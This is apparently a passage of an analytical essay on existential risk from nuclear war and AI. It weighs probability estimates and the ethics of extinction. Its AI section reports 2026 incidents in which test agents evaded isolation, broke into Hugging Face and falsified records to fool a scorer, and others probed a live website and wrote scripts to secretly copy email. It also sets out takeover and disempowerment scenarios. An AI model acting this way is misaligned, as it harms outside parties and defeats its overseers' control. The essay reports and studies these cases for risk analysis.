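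*Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* calls a worldwide collapse very unlikely. No country could destroy more than about 65,000 square kilometres in a first strike, an area equal to 3.4% of the world's urban land. This is weak evidence against collapse, because the destroyed area might contain many of the capitals, refineries and ports that everyone else relies on. A famine would also extend far beyond the bombed cities.

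The arguments for eventual recovery are better. The essay cites a list of them by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez. People have survived and rebuilt after terrible disasters before. Survivors could live on existing supplies for a while as they learned to produce their own. The damage would be uneven, so some places would start from a much better position than others. As the population fell, survivors would end up in separate groups whose fates depended less on one another.

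The last point can have a large effect. Suppose 100 isolated groups each had a 90% chance of dying out. If their fates were independent, the chance that all of them died out would be 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. But a long winter or a new disease could strike all of them at once, which would make the chance much higher. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. A pandemic that the present world could contain might be far more dangerous to survivors with no laboratories or hospitals.

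Survivors might also rebuild a much worse civilisation. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that the most important long-term effect of a nuclear war may be on the values of the civilisation that follows, rather than on the chance of extinction. If a dictatorship came to dominate the recovering world and never fell, that could be an existential catastrophe even with billions of people alive. No past case shows how likely this is, because no global civilisation has ever collapsed and recovered.

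### A chain with numbers

*Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* multiplies three estimates to get a yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war.

| Link | Estimate | Basis | Yearly chance so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A nuclear detonation in war | 1.31% a year | Metaculus forecast | 1.31% |
| Too little food for the world, given a detonation | 4.22% | Simulation of a million possible wars | 0.055% |
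| Extinction, given too little food | One in a million | Typical lifespan of a mammal species | 5.5 in 10 billion |

For the second link, the simulation drew the number of detonations and the share that would hit cities from the Metaculus forecasts. It drew the soot per kiloton from a wide range based on the estimates of Reisner's and Toon's teams, then counted how often total soot exceeded 84 million tonnes. The result, 4.22%, averages over the dispute about soot, so it would change a good deal if either team is right. Combined with the first link, it implies a chance of about 5% per century that the world could not feed everyone even with good adaptation, which would be among the worst disasters in history.

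The final figure is tiny because of the third link, which is also the least secure. Mammal species typically last about a million years, so the chance that one dies out in an ordinary year is about one in a million. But the third link should be the chance of extinction after a nuclear war and a worldwide famine, which an ordinary year doesn't represent. The author supports the estimate with Rodriguez's arguments and Oman's guess, but Oman's range is 10 to 100 times higher. The author replies that Oman was considering 150 million tonnes of soot, and that 84 million would be less dangerous. That is true, but some of the simulated wars would produce more than 84 million tonnes, and those are the most likely to cause extinction.

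The author then combines this result with a lower estimate, based on the death tolls of past wars, of about 6 in 100 trillion per year. The geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product) is about 6 in a trillion. This step is hard to defend because past wars are a poor guide to extinction, for the reasons already given. Also, someone who thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should take the ordinary average, which is about 47 times higher than the geometric mean. The author accepts that people should be sceptical of any model that produces such small numbers, since the model may be wrong.

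### Why Toby Ord's estimate is so much higher

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in 1,000 over the next hundred years, or one in 100,000 a year. That is about 18,000 times the result of the three-link chain and 1.7 million times the author's final figure. Ord's estimate is not quite comparable with the chain's result, because it includes permanent collapse as well as extinction.

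The first two links cannot explain the gap. Even if a nuclear war causing a worldwide food shortage were certain every year, the chain would give a risk of one in a million a year, a tenth of Ord's estimate. The dispute about soot matters even less. On Toon's figure, it takes 324 detonations over cities to cause such a shortage, and the forecasters gave only a 39% chance of more than 100 detonations of any kind. The probability of the second link could therefore rise from 4.22% to at most 39%, which would multiply the final result by about nine.

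The difference has to come from the last link. If one keeps the chain's first two links and assumes that all the danger comes through famine, Ord's figure requires about 1.8% of such famines to end in an existential catastrophe, compared with one in a million in the chain. A rate of 1.8% is not absurd. For example, it would result if half of these famines caused civilisation to collapse everywhere and one in 28 of those collapses were permanent. Even with Oman's highest guess for extinction, the chain's estimate would be about 180 times lower than Ord's. Most of Ord's risk would therefore have to come from survivors never recovering, unless he thinks extinction is much more likely than Oman does. Some forecasters evidently do, since the superforecasters' median for nuclear extinction by 2050 in the tournament works out, per year, at about a third of Ord's figure, although it counts only extinction.

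Some estimates of the long-term damage are higher still. A comment on *nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, an online post, cites two models by the researcher David Denkenberger, in which a full-scale nuclear war reduces the value of humanity's future by 24% and 7%. The commenter thinks both figures are too high. If the chance of a full-scale war is roughly 0.14% a year, even the lower figure implies an expected loss of about one part in 10,000 of the future's value every year, ten times what Ord's estimate implies. Better fire models could narrow the dispute about famine, but they would do little to settle the dispute about long-term damage, which depends on whether a ruined civilisation can rebuild and what it would become.

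## Artificial intelligence: from misuse and accidents to the loss of everything

Estimates of nuclear risk start from an event that has not happened since 1945, but harms from artificial intelligence have already occurred. AI systems have broken into other companies' computers without anyone telling them to, and criminals have used AI tools to automate attacks. The disagreement is about whether harms like these could lead to an existential catastrophe, and by what route.

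### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the best-documented case, from July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. The models worked as agents, taking long series of actions on a computer without a person approving each one. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they got past both barriers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

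Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the exercises. They soon found a way to work out the required answers without solving the tasks, but they assumed in their written reasoning that an automated scorer would check their method, although OpenAI had not set up any such check. The main aim of the attack seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

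OpenAI reports in its technical account that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and copied some private data. OpenAI's own customers lost nothing.

The incident went through the first two steps of the path that Sienicki and Sienicki trace from a hazardous process to an existential outcome. A dangerous process began without anyone intending it and had real effects on another company. The third step, large-scale spread, occurred only to a small extent, since the agents reached a handful of outside services and did not disrupt daily life anywhere.

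People intervened, but slowly. In May, one team inside OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It then stopped the tests, and by 25 July it had shut down the model mainly responsible.

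The barriers also depended on each other more than OpenAI had realised. The agents used the program that supplied their software packages both to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, so one weak point defeated both kinds of isolation. The number of agents did not provide much protection either, because they were copies of one or two models and their decisions to join in or refuse were not independent. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began soon joined in, although they recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task.

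All this happened under test conditions. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and the main model was a research prototype it never intended to release. The case is therefore weaker evidence about the AI products people use every day. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also didn't cover whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, which is the most important question for escalation.

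Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gives a more alarming personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She writes that compared with known cases of AI cheating from six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She is judging by the size of the group, how the agents cooperated, how ambitious their plans were and how deceptive they were. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden, lasting foothold inside an AI company. From there they could draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them, while the company handed over more and more of its work. A takeover would become possible once governments and armed forces depended on the same AI systems.

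Being halfway in this sense doesn't imply a 50% probability, because the remaining steps could each be much harder than the ones already taken. The July incident also provides little evidence about how governments would behave. The agents tampered with some of their records to fool a scorer, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Cotra warns that agents that did try to deceive humans would leave fewer traces, so a year without another such discovery would be weak evidence of safety.

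### Later incidents

More cases soon followed. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under a disclosure policy that OpenAI adopted in September. In October, researchers at Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. The agents then probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for confidential data, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

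The total depends on what counts as an incident. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that the state alleges the company had admitted internally to at least 80 cases of agents acting outside their limits. OpenAI disputes this. *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading AI company, were investigating tens of thousands of episodes.

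These counts do little to narrow the estimate of overall risk. As with nuclear near misses, a higher count means incidents are more frequent but also that more of them have ended without catastrophe, so the upper limit on the risk hardly moves. That limit also depends on the assumption most in doubt, that future agents will be like present ones.

People can also easily blame AI for harms it didn't cause. In November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said a contact of his believed that superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary explanations, including a router installation at the aviation authority, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft.

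Many experts expect much larger harms soon, but a "catastrophe" in their forecasts can be far smaller than an existential catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

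In this survey, an outcome is catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, about one person in 8,000, or financial losses above $100 billion. The $200 billion cyber incident that Henderson and colleagues modelled would therefore qualify even if it killed no one. So would the attack that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned of in September. He thought that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might be capable of taking over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Saeri and colleagues also put permanent authoritarian rule in this category, although humanity would recover from a million deaths and such rule might never end. Because the category includes such different outcomes, we can't infer the level of existential risk from the survey's percentages.

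### Three routes that need separate evidence

Writers on AI describe three main routes from present harms to existential catastrophe. Many people might obtain AI and use it to deliberately cause damage. People might lose control of highly capable systems. Or many smaller harms and dependencies might slowly weaken society until it fails or can no longer govern itself. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that these routes may have different causes and may require different safeguards.

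The Hugging Face attack is evidence about loss of control. A single company held the main model, no criminal had obtained it, and nobody had ordered the agents to attack, so keeping the model from others would not have prevented the incident. AND Magazine's *Part 2* gives an example of misuse, an FBI warning on 13 November 2026 that hackers were using an open-source AI tool to automate intrusions from reconnaissance to data theft. That case shows what happens when a tool spreads, but it is not evidence about whether AI systems will act against their operators' wishes.

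Evidence about one route to catastrophe can also apply to another if they share a mechanism. The July agents got into Hugging Face partly with passwords and access keys that people had left exposed on the internet, which a human attacker could also have used. The incident is therefore good evidence that important computer systems are easy to break into, which matters for both misuse and loss of control, but it isn't evidence that criminals want to end civilisation.

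### Misuse and the vulnerable world

In 2019 Nick Bostrom described conditions under which the spread of a technology could do far more damage than the few explosions that Snow's forecast required. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, sets out his argument. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first moves well away from what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The default condition has three features:

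1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
3. People and states have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom imagined "easy nukes" to show how these features could combine with a new technology. The first atomic bombs cost the United States more than $20 billion in today's money, but nobody in the 1930s could have known that they would be so hard to make. If physicists had instead found a simple, cheap method that anyone could use, no treaty between a few governments could have contained the bomb.

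Some invented figures show why the number of holders matters so much in this case. If one adult in ten million wanted to destroy a city whatever the consequences, there would be about 600 such people in the world. Almost none of them can get a bomb while getting one takes the resources of a state. If bombs became cheap and each of these people had a 1% chance of succeeding in any year, they would destroy about six cities a year. If the police could stop 99% of those attacks, the rate would fall to about one city every 17 years. The argument therefore requires not only cheap bombs but also people who would use them and a failure to stop nearly all of those people.

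Even then, devastation is a weaker claim than extinction. Bostrom's paper sets the threshold for devastation at a disaster as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. Someone could accept the hypothesis and still think humanity would probably recover.

Nielsen considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's explosives well, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also argues that an easy route to ruin could exist without having turned up by accident, because very few of the possible arrangements of matter arise by chance, whereas people who understand the science can search for the dangerous ones directly.

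Nielsen calls the alternative the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even if policing and global government stay as weak as they are now. He came to think that which hypothesis is true depends on more than the laws of physics. Whether a germ can start a pandemic, for instance, depends partly on the immunity people already have. A world could therefore become less vulnerable without losing any scientific knowledge.

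AI matters to this argument mainly because it might give ordinary people skills that only specialists have now. Biology is the most worrying example. In a randomised trial published in 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind needed to produce a virus, some with help from AI models of mid-2025 and the others with only the internet. Very few people in either group completed the core tasks, and those with AI did not do significantly better. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the models have improved since. Still, the trial suggests that people who can get instructions from a chatbot often cannot carry them out.

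Anthropic sets separate thresholds for AI that helps people make known chemical and biological weapons and AI that helps them make novel ones. Governments have some experience with known weapons, including how far they spread and which treatments work. If AI helped many more people make them, attacks would become more frequent but not necessarily much larger. A novel weapon could be far more destructive than anything on record, but making one would probably take more skill, so fewer people could do it. Assuming that attacks would be as frequent as the first kind and as severe as the second would repeat the error of treating every detonation as an all-out war.

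### Defence, time and resilience

Many people who take misuse seriously doubt that stopping the spread of AI is the best answer. Helen Toner, an expert on AI policy, argues for using the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Defenders can use that time to repair software, screen orders for dangerous genetic material or prepare treatments. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a "normal technology", also put resilience ahead of keeping AI in a few hands. They expect institutions to adopt AI slowly enough to adjust to it.

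The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) compares this view with two others. Some people think AI is overhyped and worry more about fraud and wasted money. Others expect systems so autonomous and powerful that people may lose control of them. The Federation recommends measures that would be useful whichever view is right. These include delaying wide access to capabilities that favour attackers while strengthening defences, and preparing public health systems and computer networks for attacks that still happen. It adds that resilience does not justify tolerating risks that people could prevent at the source.

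Computer security offers some support for the optimists. AND Magazine reports that AI helped researchers find two critical flaws in the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, and that American agencies told organisations to install the repairs at once or take their systems offline. One such discovery could protect many sites. But organisations that are slow to act remain open to attack, and attackers can use the same tools to find flaws.

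The buffer is also short. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, though the lag in a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. Three months is long enough to repair a website but not to rebuild a country's hospitals or stockpile a new vaccine. Adaptation therefore looks most promising against cyberattacks and least promising against a disease that spreads faster than people can make a treatment. A biological attack could kill a great many people before anyone adapted, but one would still need to explain how it could lead to extinction.

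### Loss of control

People use "loss of control" for events of very different size, much as they use "disaster" in arguments about the bomb. A United Nations scientific panel uses it to mean that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November 2026 that loss-of-control events were already happening, and he cited the July agents. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use the same words for a world in which AI systems hold political control over humanity. Anyone who argues from failures to control individual systems to AI control over humanity needs to explain how one would lead to the other.

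Michael Vermeer's team at RAND examined nuclear weapons as part of a wider study of how AI could cause human extinction. They started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count a collapse that left survivors.

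The team also considered engineered diseases and climate change. Disease was a plausible threat, but even a germ that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that an AI could probably come closer to killing everyone with a combination of diseases, but it would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable if an AI had them produced on an industrial scale without international monitors noticing.

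The team concluded that an AI would fail in its attempt if it lacked any one of four things. The July incident provides only slight evidence for one of them.

| What the AI would need | Nearest evidence from the July incident |
| --- | --- |
| The objective of causing extinction | None; the apparent aim was to pass a test |
| Control of key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants | None; the agents took over computers only |
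| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough | Slight; agents persuaded other agents and falsified some records |
| The ability to keep going without human support | None; the agents relied on computers that people maintained |

Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The first requirement is open to dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophic behaviour does not require malice, because a system might harm people while pursuing some other goal. Vermeer replies, in effect, that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, since hunting down the last isolated groups takes deliberate effort. His reply is strong for extinction but much weaker for a permanent loss of human control, which could leave everyone alive and which the team did not study.

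A more basic objection is that a study of known means cannot show the limits of what a far more capable system could do. Some people expect a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far surpasses humans, to use technology that nobody has yet invented, such as advanced nanotechnology. Nielsen offers the analogy of a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, where fire is almost unknown and the inhabitants have no reason to fear it. Once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could set the whole surface alight, a danger that a survey of the planet's known dangers would have missed.

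The RAND study sets no upper limit on the risk from superintelligence, so the objection is correct on that point. But the objection doesn't establish a minimum risk, because the possibility of an unknown weapon is not evidence that one exists. Anyone who believes that a superintelligence would almost certainly succeed needs a further argument about how quickly it could invent, build and use something new while people tried to stop it. The RAND findings remain useful for systems limited to known means, including all those involved in the incidents of 2026.

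Cappelen and colleagues try to estimate the danger without specifying a weapon. They reason that AI will destroy humanity if it becomes extremely powerful and nothing then prevents it from doing so. Humanity can survive in four main ways:

1. Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. People ban the research that would make it so.
3. Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
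4. People reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Any one of these four safeguards would be enough to prevent destruction, so all four have to fail for it to happen. If each had a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it had failed, the probability of destruction would be 0.5^4, or about 6%. To lower that to 1%, one would have to be about 68% confident in each safeguard. Moderate optimism about every safeguard can therefore still leave a substantial risk. This also shifts the burden of proof to sceptics, who have to explain which of the four will save us and why.

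But Cappelen and colleagues get this result partly by treating destruction as certain once all four safeguards fail, which leaves out the difficulties that the RAND team studied. They also consider a few thousand years rather than a century, and they count a drastic, lasting fall in population or a general loss of human autonomy as failing to survive. Their 6% is therefore a poor comparison with forecasts of extinction by 2100. RAND's analysis has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out means of destruction that nobody has thought of.

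### Harms that accumulate

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh finds another gap in the four ways to survive. If scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity is safe under the model above, but weaker systems that spread through banking, government and the armed forces could still make society fragile.

Her argument relies on the distinction between decisive and accumulative risk made by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who writes on the philosophy of AI. Decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an irrecoverable decline, as a takeover by a superintelligence might. Accumulative risk comes from many lesser harms and weaknesses that build up until some trigger leads to the same result. A healthier society would have survived the trigger, which can be so small that looking at it alone would not reveal the danger.

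Vredenburgh's main example is a financial crisis. As banks reduce the cash they hold in reserve, each can still borrow from the others when it runs short, so nothing appears wrong. Once reserves fall below a certain level, a shock the system used to absorb can bring down many banks together. Earlier failures had been too mild to make anyone tighten the rules.

A simple calculation shows when harms accumulate and when people repair them one by one. Let R₀ be the reserve that a society starts with, d the amount that each harm removes, and s the amount that people restore before the next one. If s is smaller than d, the reserve after n harms is

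Rₙ = R₀ − n(d − s)

Suppose the reserve starts at 100 and the system fails at 40. Harms arrive once a year, each removes 5, and repairs restore 4 before the next one. The reserve loses a net 1 each time, so the system fails after 60 harms, or 60 years. If harms arrive twice as often, repairs restore only 2 between them, and the system fails after 20 harms, or 10 years. If repairs restored the full 5 each time, the system would never fail, however many harms occurred. The number of incidents matters much less than the gap between damage and repair.

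OpenAI's experience illustrates the gap on a small scale. After agents took over and crashed the package software, the company took it offline on 5 July, removed shared passwords and blocked the weaknesses it had found. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found a new way to leave messages and reach the internet. The repairs fixed particular faults but left hundreds of capable agents with the same access to the same software. The attacks stopped when OpenAI later cut off that access and shut down the model.

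Several things could make harms compound across a whole society. Firms might all rely on a few AI models, so that one fault would weaken them all at once. Harm might also spread to the institutions that could repair it, as when false information makes voters distrust the regulators who could fix the problem. Vredenburgh adds that no single decision may seem large enough to justify caution. Each new use of AI brings a clear benefit and adds very little risk, but the total risk from thousands of uses may be serious. She suggests measuring the resilience of the whole system directly, as central banks do when they test whether banks could withstand a sudden shock.

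The financial example supports only part of the route, however. The crisis of 2008 shows that hidden weaknesses can build up for years and then cause many failures at once. But the economy recovered, and governments then raised reserve requirements and introduced those tests. To show that accumulative risk is existential, one has to explain why people could not recover and make similar reforms after an AI crisis, even over several generations.

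Gradual disempowerment is one proposed explanation. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that governments and markets serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of that work better and more cheaply, these institutions would have less reason to do what people want. People could lose influence a little at a time, without any AI system seizing power or any single incident alarming enough to make them stop.

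In Sienicki and Sienicki's account, people first transfer important authority to AI, then their ability to influence events weakens, and finally they lose every realistic means of getting it back. Transferring authority does not by itself mean losing control. A government that lets AI draft its budget still has control if elected ministers can understand the budget, reject it and employ people to write another. The danger grows as those people lose their skills, or as switching the system off becomes too disruptive to consider. It would be hardest to show that the loss was permanent.

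This kind of dependence is also part of Cotra's takeover scenario, in which agents gain control of a company and then of governments because people have already handed over so much of the work. Here accumulation and loss of control share a mechanism, so evidence of growing dependence would be a reason to raise one's estimate of both. It would be useful to measure whether organisations can still operate for a week without their AI systems, and how many people could still do the work.

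## Weighing a certain limited loss against a small chance of extinction

Some harm from nuclear weapons or AI is close to certain, while the chance that either will kill everyone this century may be a few per cent or far less than one in a million. Snow's rule ignores the size of the losses, so it can't be used to decide which danger deserves more effort.

### Counting only people alive today

Suppose a government can prevent either a disaster that is certain to kill one million people or a small chance of one that would kill all 8 billion. If every death counts equally and people not yet born don't count at all, the two expected losses are equal when the chance of extinction is

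1 million / 8 billion = 1/8,000 = 0.0125%

At this break-even probability of extinction, the expected loss from extinction equals the certain lesser loss. Above it, the government saves more lives on average by preventing the extinction risk.

The break-even probability is proportional to the lesser loss. It is one in 800,000 for a certain loss of 10,000 people and 1.25% for a certain loss of 100 million. It is higher when the greater disaster is smaller, so if that disaster would kill only a tenth of humanity, the break-even probability for a loss of one million rises to 0.125%. If the lesser loss is only 50% likely, the break-even probability halves.

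Few policies remove a risk completely, so we should compare the break-even probability with how much a policy lowers the risk. A programme that cuts the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.99% saves 800,000 lives on average, which is worse than saving a million for certain, even though the original risk was 80 times the break-even level. The calculation also leaves out the difference between causing deaths and failing to prevent them. Many people who would use it to choose which disaster to prevent would refuse to kill a million people to make extinction slightly less likely.

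If only present lives count, extinction and lesser catastrophes can be close in expected deaths. The superforecasters' figures from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament imply about 6 million expected deaths from nuclear extinction by 2100 and at least 31 million from nuclear catastrophes short of extinction. Anyone who counts only present lives should therefore worry more about nuclear wars that leave survivors. For AI, the same group's figures imply about 30 million expected deaths from extinction and at least 14 million from lesser catastrophes.

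### Parfit's comparison

On this count, extinction is hardly worse than a disaster that spares a few people. The philosopher Derek Parfit challenged that view on the last pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The New York Review of Books sets out his comparison in a 2021 review of Ord's *The Precipice*. Parfit asked readers to consider three outcomes:

1. World peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
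3. A nuclear war that kills 100%.

Everyone can agree that a war that kills 99% of people is worse than peace, and that a war that kills everyone is worse still. Parfit guessed that most people would think the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because killing the last 1% would also destroy everything that humanity might have gone on to do and enjoy.

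With today's population, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion people and the total war kills another 80 million. Parfit's conclusion must therefore rest on the lost future. Let F be the value of that future, measured in lives, and let r be the chance that the survivors of the 99% war rebuild and go on to have it. The 99% war costs 7.92 billion lives plus (1 − r)F, for the chance that the survivors never recover. The total war costs a further 80 million lives plus rF. The second difference is greater if

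(2r − 1) × F > 7.84 billion

If the survivors are sure to recover, the second difference is greater as long as F exceeds about 8 billion lives, or roughly one more generation. If their chance of recovery is 60%, F has to exceed 39 billion. At 50% or less, the second difference can't be greater however valuable the future is, because the 99% war would already have destroyed at least half of the future's expected value. Parfit has to assume both that future lives count and that a remnant of 80 million people would probably recover.

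### Schell's prohibition and Bostrom's rule

Two years before Parfit's book, the American journalist Jonathan Schell argued in *The Fate of the Earth* that we have no right to gamble with extinction and must act as if we knew that a nuclear war would end the species. He granted that nobody could be certain of this, though he thought a nuclear war might kill everyone by destroying the ozone layer. But he reasoned that people who lose an ordinary bet can recover and try again, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so. He therefore considered the stake infinite in human terms, so that even a fraction of it would still be infinite.

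If extinction is infinitely bad, the break-even probability is zero for any finite loss. Schell's argument therefore holds even if his mechanism is wrong. The New York Review of Books reports that the ozone theory has not held up, but any other mechanism with a one in a billion chance of causing extinction would support the argument just as well. However, the argument can then no longer be used to rank risks, because half of an infinite expected loss is still infinite, so halving the chance of extinction would achieve nothing.

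In *A Small Chance of Disaster*, the philosopher John Broome (2013) rejects the premise. He argues that because humanity is a finite species on a finite planet, there must be a limit to how bad anything that happens here can be. He is answering the economist Martin Weitzman, who put no limit on how bad a climate catastrophe could be, but his reply applies equally to Schell. Schell's defenders could drop the arithmetic and say that no generation has the right to risk the existence of all later ones. They would still have to explain what that principle requires when every available choice carries some risk of extinction.

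Nick Bostrom offers a rule of thumb for ranking risks. He advises people who act out of impersonal concern for humanity to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls it a rule of thumb because people have other moral aims too. The rule assumes that the future is so valuable that any realistic difference in the chance of keeping it outweighs everything else. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, quote his conservative estimate that humanity's future could contain at least 10^16 (10,000 trillion) lives of normal length. On that estimate, the certain loss of one million people is as bad as a one in 10 billion chance of extinction.

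Bostrom's rule can go wrong even with a future that large. It would favour a policy that caused a billion deaths but raised the probability of an acceptable outcome by a millionth of a percentage point. That increase is worth only 100 million of the 10^16 future lives, so the policy's expected loss is ten times its expected gain. The rule works as a shortcut only when the options differ substantially in existential risk, or when they differ little in anything else.

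### People who never exist

The most direct objection to both Parfit and Bostrom is that people who never exist lose nothing. Broome thinks most of us find it good to improve people's lives but neutral to add extra people, a view he calls the intuition of neutrality. Someone who holds this view can still object to extinction because it would kill everyone alive, but has no obvious reason to object to the absence of later generations. If only the deaths of living people count, the break-even probability is again one in 8,000.

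One reply is that future people might have weaker claims than present people but still have some. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue that many objections wrongly assume that any claim to be brought into existence would have to be as strong as an existing person's claim to be helped. If weaker claims are possible, a future of Bostrom's size still dominates the comparison. Counting each possible person as a thousandth of a living one leaves the equivalent of 10 trillion lives and makes the break-even probability one in 10 million. For the future to matter less than the present population, each possible person would have to count for less than about a millionth of a living one. This reply won't persuade anyone who insists that the right weight is exactly zero.

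The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to care about humanity's survival that doesn't depend on the interests of possible people. He imagines that we learn the world will end in a century, or that no more babies can be born. He thinks we would find this profoundly depressing, because much of what we do, such as searching for a cure for cancer or building fairer institutions, has a point only if others come after us. This gives the living a stake in humanity's survival, but a limited one. It also applies mainly to an end that people see coming, since nobody would have to live with the knowledge of a sudden, unexpected extinction.

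### A future that stays dangerous

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count in full. He objects that high existential risk, if it continues, makes any single reduction in risk much less valuable than people suppose.

Suppose each century of civilisation has the value V, and that every century carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity can then expect to last about 1/r centuries, so its future is worth V/r. Now suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as they were. The probability of extinction falls by f × r, and the gain is

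f × r × V/r = f × V

The risk r cancels out. Even a policy that eliminated this century's risk would gain only V, the value of a single century, because humanity would face the same risk in the next one.

The New York Review of Books uses Ord's estimate of a one in six existential risk this century to show the value of a lasting reduction. If the risk stayed at one in six, the future would be worth 6V. Halving the risk permanently would make the future worth 12V, a gain of 6V. By Thorstad's formula, halving it for this century alone would gain only half of V, a twelfth as much.

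We can turn this into a break-even probability by assuming a steady population of 8 billion people who live to 80. That makes about 10 billion lives a century, so six centuries amount to 60 billion lives.

| What extinction would cost | Lives | Break-even probability for a certain loss of one million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the people now alive | 8 billion | 1 in 8,000 |
| A future with a one in six risk every century | 60 billion | 1 in 60,000 |
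| A future in which the risk soon falls to one in 10,000 a century | 100 trillion | 1 in 100 million |
| Bostrom's conservative estimate | 10,000 trillion | 1 in 10 billion |

If risk continues, as Thorstad assumes, the second row comes surprisingly close to the first. The third row reflects the usual reply, that the present danger is temporary. If humanity gets through it and only natural risks such as supervolcanoes remain, which Ord puts at about one in 10,000 a century, then surviving this century is worth far more. Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far. People who make this reply must believe that risk is very high now but will soon be very low and stay there.

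But they don't have to be sure of it. Someone who gave the safe future only a 10% chance would still expect about 10 trillion lives, so their break-even probability would be one in 10 million. Thorstad's argument is therefore stronger against people who treat a vast future as the default than against those who think it merely possible.

The economics paper *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds that a risk of human extinction always makes people more impatient, since it is better to consume early if everyone may die. Impatient people invest less in the future, including in measures that would make it safer.

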